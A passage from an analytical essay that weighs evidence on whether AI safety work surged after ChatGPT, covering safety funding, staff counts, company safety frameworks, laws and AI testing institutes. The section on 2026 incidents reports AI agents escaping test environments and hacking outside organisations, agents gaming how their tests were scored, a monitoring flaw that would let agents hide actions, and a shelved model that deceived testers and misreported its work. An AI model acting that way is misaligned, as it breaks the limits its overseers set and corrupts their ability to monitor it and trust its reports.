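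Growth in funding also overstates growth in the amount of work done. Some grants cover several years, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged organisations to spend more on computing power and competitive salaries. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that McAleese had listed with 10 technical FTEs in 2025. Redwood can expand a great deal with that, but its number of researchers is unlikely to rise in proportion to its budget.

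Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant also shows why a headcount from 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026.

### Government institutes

Governments had no AI safety institutes when McAleese made his first count. In 2025 he estimated that the UK's institute had 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs, the European AI Office had 50 and the American institute had 10. Those 135 FTEs made up about 12% of the field. This looks like a clear case of mainstream institutions taking up safety, and two of the three bodies date from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release.

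The British institute was also the largest employer of technical safety researchers on his list, ahead of Anthropic, which had 40. But government money is still small next to private money. The institute's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund, has just over £27 million, some of it from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private foundations.

### Growth in capabilities work

A reader of McAleese's 2025 count thought that capabilities work was growing by 30 to 40% a year, a little faster than technical safety at 21%. According to a source the reader cited, OpenAI's staff had grown from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 at the time of writing, Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and the number of machine-learning papers was doubling roughly every two years. The number of papers accepted at conferences grew by about 35% a year from 2022 to 2025, which supports the reader's general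 range.

McAleese's two counts make the comparison less unfavourable to safety than his fitted curve does. They show technical safety growing by about 30% a year, the bottom of the reader's range. On these figures, claim E is false or at best undecided for technical staff.

The share of staff working on safety seems to have fallen at the leading companies. McAleese's combined estimate for the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 55 people in 2022 to 85 in 2025, though his figure for OpenAI fell from 20 to 15. All three companies more than tripled in size over roughly the same period. However, the company totals include salespeople and lawyers, and his readers suspected that he undercounted company safety teams the most.

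Published research does not settle whether safety effort surged. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 DeepMind papers by their titles. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The fall surprised the author because Anthropic has a reputation as the safety company.

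But one commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which the analysis had missed. Another said that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, while DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science. Safety's share of a company's publications can therefore change for reasons unrelated to how its researchers spend their time. The author accepted the first point and planned a new version of the analysis.

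Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. All the philanthropic money for AI safety in Manifund's list comes to about 0.25% of that, up from about 0.14% in 2025. Although the share grew, the four companies' planned spending rose by about $315 billion, while safety grants rose by less than $1.3 billion.

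The comparison overstates spending on capabilities, since the four companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud services and for running existing models. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Still, no plausible correction would bring the two sums close. If claim E means that safety is catching up, it would require safety grants to keep tripling for several more years while capital spending stayed flat.

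### Old work under a new name

Some of the growth may come from people describing the same work differently. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the meaning of AI safety had widened from existential risk to include problems such as bias, and that ETO chose the wider meaning for its count. As a result, ETO's list of the companies with the most safety articles includes IBM and Robert Bosch, which makes car parts. It includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which publish much of their research on their own websites.

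Authors who adopt the field's fashionable vocabulary may also be more likely to end up in ETO's count. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, the team wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time on a test set. It then trained the classifier on the articles those rules had labelled.

The conference study is partly protected against this, because the same model classified the papers from every year using the same instructions. Its definition of "safety" could not widen as the word became popular. But the model read only titles and abstracts, whose wording researchers choose. Someone who studied how to fool image classifiers in 2019 and how to make chatbots break their rules in 2025 may have done similar work both times but called only the second "safety".

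However, relabelling could explain the whole rise in safety's share of conference papers since 2022 only if about 84% of the 2025 safety papers were relabelled work. Even if half of them were, the true share would have tripled in three years.

Counts of people are easier to inflate. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. McAleese took this as evidence that the field had grown, but researchers can add the label in a minute without changing jobs.

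Work and institutions can also lose the "safety" label. *A genealogy of AI safety* notes that in 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name. It describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, became part of mainstream machine learning. The technique grew partly out of safety research and is now an ordinary step in building a chatbot. An engineer who works on it full time in 2026 probably counts as a capabilities worker, though someone doing much the same work in 2017 would have been a safety researcher.

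## What companies and governments did after ChatGPT

Counts of people, papers and grants don't show how a company acts when safety work would delay a product, or how a government acts when a rule might help a rival country. Companies and governments made many promises in 2023 and 2024, when promising required little sacrifice, but competition then made those promises harder to keep. In 2026, a series of accidents provided the first substantial evidence on claim F, Shah's prediction that developers would fix the causes of failures instead of patching the failures and carrying on.

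### What became of the companies' promises

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. No accident or law had forced OpenAI to do this, and Altman had signed the extinction statement five weeks earlier, so the promise is a fair example of salience leading to safety effort.

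The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI moved the other members to different groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told reporters that it never got the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI had published no schedule for providing it and had asked nobody outside to check, so it could break the promise without the public knowing.

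Written safety frameworks have lasted longer. In a framework, a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the protections it will have in place before it goes further. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

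The deadline for publishing the safety frameworks was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the week or so before it. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with frameworks. Meta had gone more than two years after ChatGPT's release without writing one, so the public deadline probably did more than the technology to produce these documents.

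Companies have since weakened their promises to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic had pledged in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, saying it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses", and Semafor reported that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing development.

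There is a reasonable argument for both changes, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But that was just as true when Anthropic made its pledge in 2023. By 2026, stopping had become a real possibility and much more money was at stake. AI's power was also much more obvious, so on the surge view the commitments should have become firmer.

### Two early failures

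Before 2026, most of the public failures of AI models were embarrassing but did little harm. In February 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot threatened users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Within days Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, the kind of patch Shah's critics had predicted, and the following week it began to raise the limit.

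OpenAI came closer to Shah's forecast in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days, traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, and said it would hold back future releases that had behaviour problems. But some of its testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had released it anyway because users in trials liked it.

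### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their own models had broken into outside organisations during security tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's cases dated from May, and it disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. These incidents are the closest thing so far to the warning shot that Soares, Hubinger and their critics argued about in 2022, though people who thought a warning shot had to involve deaths would not count them, since nobody died.

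OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acted because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

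Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored agents working inside the company and its largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools, for any model above a certain ability. Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough checks. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the run. It also isolated riskier work from the internet more strictly and said it would revise its safety framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a rewrite.

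OpenAI estimated that monitoring would take roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It had promised the Superalignment team the same fraction in 2023, but of a different and probably much larger total, and for research rather than monitoring. Still, OpenAI took on this computing load within a month of an accident, after failing for ten months to provide the computing power it had promised when nothing had gone wrong.

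The slowdown was brief. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after it discovered the break-in.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also halted some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic said the halt lasted several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if it kept to its guardrails. The accident prompted this pause, since Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause about six months earlier. The decision was easier because its main competitor had already paused some of its own training.

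### The September escape

On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced its new controls, one of its agents escaped again. The agent was working on a search task without permission to use the internet, and it reached a public chatbot through a network service that the company had failed to block. This did much less damage than the July break-in. But Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that it was the first such case OpenAI had reported since August, and concluded that the August measures were insufficient. Transluce, an outside laboratory, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about this.

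OpenAI acknowledged the gap and stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own system to look for others. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and cut off internet access during training. Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the company announced the pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

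METR and Redwood Research reported three weeks later that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

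The most recent incident in KTVU's list from the end of November is dated 28 September. The two-month gap is mildly encouraging, but Google took four months to disclose its cases from May, so later incidents may not have been reported yet.

### The release OpenAI gave up

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said safety always involves a trade-off and the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

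OpenAI's decision to drop a finished model over safety is the best single piece of evidence that a company will make a sacrifice for safety. The model was meant for OpenAI's most popular products, and the company dropped it the day before its annual developer conference. However, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two smaller models the week before, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes a spokesperson who said that more would follow soon. Customers therefore lost one of several improvements released close together. A model that lies about its work is also a bad product, especially if it is designed to work with less supervision, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to drop it. A model that was dangerous in a way customers would never notice would be a harder test.

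### Causes or patches

The July and September escapes used different routes, and OpenAI may well have closed both. But in both cases a model went outside the limits people had set for it. The new controls mostly restrict what a model can do when it tries this, whatever its reason for trying. OpenAI's August account is precise about isolation and monitoring but vaguer about alignment. OpenAI wrote that it was applying its existing techniques at more stages of training and improving the scoring systems that discourage unsafe behaviour, and that it planned to publish more later.

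METR concluded in August that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their test would be scored. Ten years earlier, OpenAI's boat-racing program had also put its score ahead of its task. Researchers understood that failure well and wrote a great deal about it, but a version of it came back in far more capable systems. On this record, claim F has failed so far.

GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It was worse than its predecessor at staying within its task, even though OpenAI had announced its alignment changes six weeks earlier. But much of the model's training may have come before those changes, and research on causes usually takes longer than six weeks. Containment is also sensible while nobody knows how to remove the cause.

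Shah expected people to catch systems trying to deceive them before any could do so dangerously, and OpenAI's testers did catch one. He also expected developers not to redeploy a system with a serious fault, and OpenAI held that system back. But others told him that developers would patch failures well enough for capabilities work to continue, and their prediction fits July to October better than his does.

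### Anthropic's delay

By Anthropic's account, no accident prompted its next slowdown. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said it would wait longer if its security and alignment were still not good enough in January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead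 over Chinese companies.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in recent months Anthropic had moved several dozen technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. McAleese had counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in 2025. Some of the people who moved are doing security work that he might not have counted, but the transfers could still raise the total to several times his figure, and they also take people away from capabilities work. Anthropic was also revising the tasks and data it trains models on, which is closer to treating causes than anything OpenAI described in August.

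Anthropic was also trying out a 14-day waiting period. During the 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. The aim is to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to competition with other companies and to investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before, in the largest IPO on record.

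| Step | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release, July to August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic halts some reinforcement learning, summer | Unauthorised actions by its agents | Several weeks |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September | The escape on 20 September | Until 1 October |
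| OpenAI drops the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests | Permanent, as far as OpenAI has said |
| Anthropic puts off pretraining its next model, November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, because no outsider saw the original November date and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company had already listed the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, the writer believes that something was postponed. But Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before the flotation, and its shares rose by about 7% on the day of Amodei's announcement. Part of the rise may have come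 from index funds that had to buy the stock that day. Either way, investors did not treat the six-week delay as a serious loss.

The post also mentions an earlier decision that required a larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If his account is right, Anthropic has at least once been cautious enough to let a rival catch up. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

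Lifland thought the essay in which Amodei announced the delay was a good step but did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thought a deal with China would probably be necessary. His group wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that America was serious. Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that careful companies can build it safely.

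Amodei also thinks competition can push companies towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He said those companies almost always took more interest in the practice after a few candidates did this. The spread of safety frameworks from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Google DeepMind fits this account. The loosening of two of those frameworks also fits, because the same companies were watching who would release a model first. thezvi added that a company leading the race to the top also makes everyone else race faster towards superintelligence.

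### From Bletchley to Paris

Governments reacted to ChatGPT quickly. By the spring of 2023 Britain was setting up a taskforce on advanced AI, and in November it hosted the first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and America each announced an institute to test advanced models. That same week President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Governments took these steps although no accident had happened and commercial competition gave them a reason to leave companies alone. Of everything governments have done, this is the best evidence for the prediction that powerful AI would bring a surge of safety effort.

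Governments changed course just as quickly, and began to treat AI as a prize even though it was more powerful than it had been at the Bletchley summit. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On the same day a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Three weeks later the summit series moved to Paris, where the French hosts called theirs an "action" summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by hand-wringing about safety, and America and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

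The British and American governments then took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names, but changed the institutes' work in different ways. The British government said its institute would concentrate on dangers with security implications, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This narrower task still focuses on severe harm, and the institute has continued to test companies' models and fund alignment research. The American institute also continued to test models for security dangers, but the government gave it the additional tasks of assessing rival countries' AI and resisting foreign rules that Washington considered a burden on American companies.

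### Laws in Europe and the American states

The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, predated ChatGPT and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Some governments began adding such rules in 2022, and ChatGPT's release led the European Parliament to go further. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as the French company Mistral. The binding rules survived, and they require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents.

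Public attention to AI strengthened those duties, though competitive pressure nearly led to their removal. They began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, tell a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI had discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face two weeks earlier, but the accident did not affect the enforcement date, which legislators had set in 2024.

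The US Congress has passed no comparable law, and states have acted instead. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass-casualty harms and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out large models regardless of how they were used. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

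A year later Newsom signed a milder law. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. California's law requires what several companies had already promised to do, which fits Grace's model of gradual concern, in which each step makes the next one easier. California and New York had acted by the end of 2025, so they were not responding to the accidents of 2026.

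The federal government has mostly tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The White House accord

In June 2026, before the accidents came to light, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine the most advanced models before their public release. The American law firm Crowell & Moring thought he was reacting to the models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). So even a president who opposed regulation had responded when a danger became more noticeable. The scheme would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, though, because the models involved were unreleased and still being tested.

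Calls for binding rules grew louder after the summer's accidents, but the Trump administration moved away from regulation. In late September Trump said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

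Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and after release, and to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board will see that the company deals with any problems. The accord specifically mentions models that hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways, as had happened over the summer, so the accidents influenced what the companies promised. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding". It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, and it leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test.

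In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to Biden that included outside testing before release. Three years later, after several break-ins, the federal government was still relying on companies' promises. This is close to what Soares had predicted for governments. Hubinger had been more hopeful about companies, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic support his view. But OpenAI has not announced a shift to alignment as large as the one Larsen had predicted.

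The administration has responded to the accidents to some extent. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is investigating several AI companies and is likely to demand documents and testimony from executives, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said he will enforce existing law strictly, but he has also warned companies against using safety to win rules that shut out competitors. A new task force is considering how existing liability law applies to AI. In September, America and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, despite their competition.

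Two months after signing the accord, Amodei asked Congress to go much further and require a risk assessment when a company starts training an advanced model or using it internally, as well as when it releases one. All the publicly known break-ins of 2026 happened before release or in tests, so rules about release would have come too late. Under his proposal, government agencies or auditors they license would test the models, and officials could stop a company from training or using a model that was too dangerous. Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in many areas.

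In early December the accord's signatories met officials at the White House and agreed on dates. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim" to hold the first meeting of its board committee.

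## Whether the later effort depended on the early work

The case for discounting early work depended on the assumption that later workers would come unprompted (claim G). After ChatGPT's release, companies, governments and universities did take up AI safety to some extent, but many of the people, ideas and grants they used came from the small field that already existed.

### The training method behind ChatGPT

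ChatGPT came partly out of early safety research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught programs to do what people wanted without anyone writing down a goal. They presented the method as a step towards addressing the concern that an AI system's objectives might not match people's values, for which they cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among other sources.

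A person watches two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to give each clip a score r, on the assumption that

P(the person prefers clip A to clip B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If one clip scores one point more than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The program trains to earn high scores while people judge samples of its behavior. With at most five hours of human answers, the programs learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks that the team tried. About an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

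This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI (2022) used to train ChatGPT. Trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked the model's answers, and the model learned to give answers that they would rank highly. According to Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Geoffrey Irving started a team at OpenAI in 2018 to apply the method to language models, Christiano later took it over, and Ryan Lowe led the work of putting the results into products. Safety researchers therefore helped to bring about the release of ChatGPT, the largest salience event of the period, although the discount argument assumes that such events are independent of early safety work.

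But other people had the idea first. Christiano and colleagues listed ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on learning from human ratings or rankings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make the approach work on much harder tasks. They collected about a hundred times as many judgements as the earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

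Adam Gleave also gave AI Impacts a reason in 2019 to expect that somebody would do this anyway. He thought many commercially valuable uses of AI would require developers to solve narrow versions of the safety problems, and that researchers were already noticing how few goals they could write down precisely.

### From the early teams to the new institutions

Several people who co-wrote the 2017 paper later shaped institutions in the field. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. Longterm Wiki lists Dario Amodei and Tom Brown among the seven former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, already a major donor to the field, led Anthropic's first investment round, though ordinary investors and customers have since supplied far more money.

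Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021. When Filan (2021) interviewed him that December, he was at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he had founded. In 2022 Beth Barnes, who had also worked on alignment at OpenAI, started a group at the center to test models for dangerous abilities. The group tested GPT-4 before its release and became the independent organisation METR in late 2023.

METR also helped Anthropic develop the first responsible scaling policy (*Have we already lost*, 2026), a kind of safety framework that OpenAI and Google DeepMind then copied. Such frameworks later became part of the Seoul promises and California's law, so a few people at a non-profit helped shape rules for the whole industry.

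Government institutes hired from the early field too. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at its new institute, and Irving became chief scientist of the British one. The British taskforce's advisory board, announced in September 2023, included Christiano, but also the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and Bengio.

People already in the field also wrote the two public statements of 2023 and collected the signatures, though the famous signatories had their own reasons for worrying. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, dates from 2014, and the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction, was a few months old when ChatGPT came out. This history somewhat supports Grace's claim that early speakers make it easier for later ones to follow.

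### How people entered the field

Asya Bergal interviewed Shah and Gleave for AI Impacts in 2019 and now works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds recruitment and training and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Her *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Her team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from.

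| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

Altogether, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal warned that her team had found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruiting. The respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought those organisations to mind.

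A bigger problem for claim G is that the survey mostly captures influences from 2020 to 2022, so it is good evidence of how people joined the field when it was small, but it can't show how they joined after ChatGPT. ChatGPT's absence from Bergal's longer table of influences means little, because that table lists only programmes, organisations and writers.

Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that it is now more common for them to encounter it directly. Newcomers may therefore depend less on the old community, although they often first encounter AI safety through a course or fellowship that members of that community set up.

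80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* credits language models with some of the field's growth but argues that the field would not have grown "nearly as much" without deliberate recruiting. This adds little independent evidence, because 80,000 Hours does such recruiting itself and the survey it cites comes from Coefficient Giving. Its main example is BlueDot Impact, an organisation whose introductory courses have reached over 7,000 people. Almost 1,000 of them now work on AI safety full-time. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the courses made each of these nearly 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers.

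The 10% is an assumption. BlueDot's figure of 1,000 also looks too high to compare with other counts, since McAleese found only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field in 2025. Unless nearly everyone in the field took a BlueDot course, BlueDot must be counting many jobs that McAleese left out.

Bergal also collected personal accounts, choosing people she thought were doing important work. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He got a personal grant in 2022, joined the MATS programme in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He told her that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

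Others described a smaller effect. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants for AI governance, thought that meeting people at Oxford who were already interested in AI safety had made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. One of Bergal's colleagues said that a grant and a fellowship had made them useful much faster, but that they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. If most people are like these two, the early field mainly brought people in sooner, and most of them would probably have joined eventually without it.

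### People who came by other routes

Hinton attributed his change of mind to what he had learned about digital systems, not to the safety field. Bengio is a mixed case. The arguments came from the early safety field, but he did not take them seriously until ChatGPT prompted him to.

Security officials had their own reasons to care about AI. Governments have worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons for decades, and officials don't need a theory of misaligned superintelligence to want a model tested when it gets better at helping with either. The Trump administration dismissed most of the safety field's concerns but still set up a voluntary testing scheme when models became better at hacking.

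Most of the new academic authors have no visible tie to the early field either. About five in six of the 2026 conference papers on safety had no link to the early field's organisations or funders, which is the best evidence for claim G.

However, a search for funders and employers can't detect borrowed ideas. A professor who has never met anybody from the early field may still work on improving RLHF. Such training methods are among the most popular subjects in those 2026 papers, along with interpretability, which Chris Olah and others in the early field did much to establish. Academics had other sources for both subjects, so the early field doesn't deserve credit for all of this work, but counting links probably underestimates its influence.

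### How much of the surge has to depend on early work

A later team can have links to an earlier one without having needed it. If Christiano had not been available, the American institute would have appointed somebody else, perhaps someone less concerned about catastrophe. In that case, the institute would have had the same budget but done different work. The early field may therefore have influenced what the new institutions do more than whether they exist.

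The surge can also depend only partly on the early work. In the worked example, 400 people work for seven years, then 10,000 work for the last three. The table shows the value of one more early year, relative to its value in a world without a surge, if some of the surge grows in proportion to the early work.

| Share of the surge that depends on early work | Value of one early year |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
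| One sixth | 34% |
| One third | 56% |
| Half | 78% |
| Two thirds | About 100% |
| All | 143% |

About one sixth of 2026 safety papers have a link to the early field. If that share were the right measure of dependence, early work would still be heavily discounted, but a year of it would keep nearly three times as much value as someone who expected an unprompted surge would have thought.

Bringing people in sooner also has a large effect. Suppose all 10,000 would have come anyway, but a year later. The early work then accounts for 10,000 of the surge's 30,000 person-years, which puts it in the one-third row. Brewer's six months would account for half as much, which is the one-sixth row. So the discount could be much too steep even if early workers did not create the surge.

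Given the actual headcount, the question matters less for the few hundred people in the field in 2022. Even if none of the growth above the earlier trend depended on them, it reduced the value of an early year by only about 15%. Claim G matters more if one also counts the academics, security officials and company staff missing from McAleese's figures.

### Whether early safety work sped up AI

Ord expected labour spent on growth to multiply later safety work, but the same labour can also multiply capabilities work. The main dispute is about RLHF. In a comment on Christiano's 2023 post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra investment of about $10 billion would have, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He also claimed that the only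 other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. But DeepMind had published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT's release.

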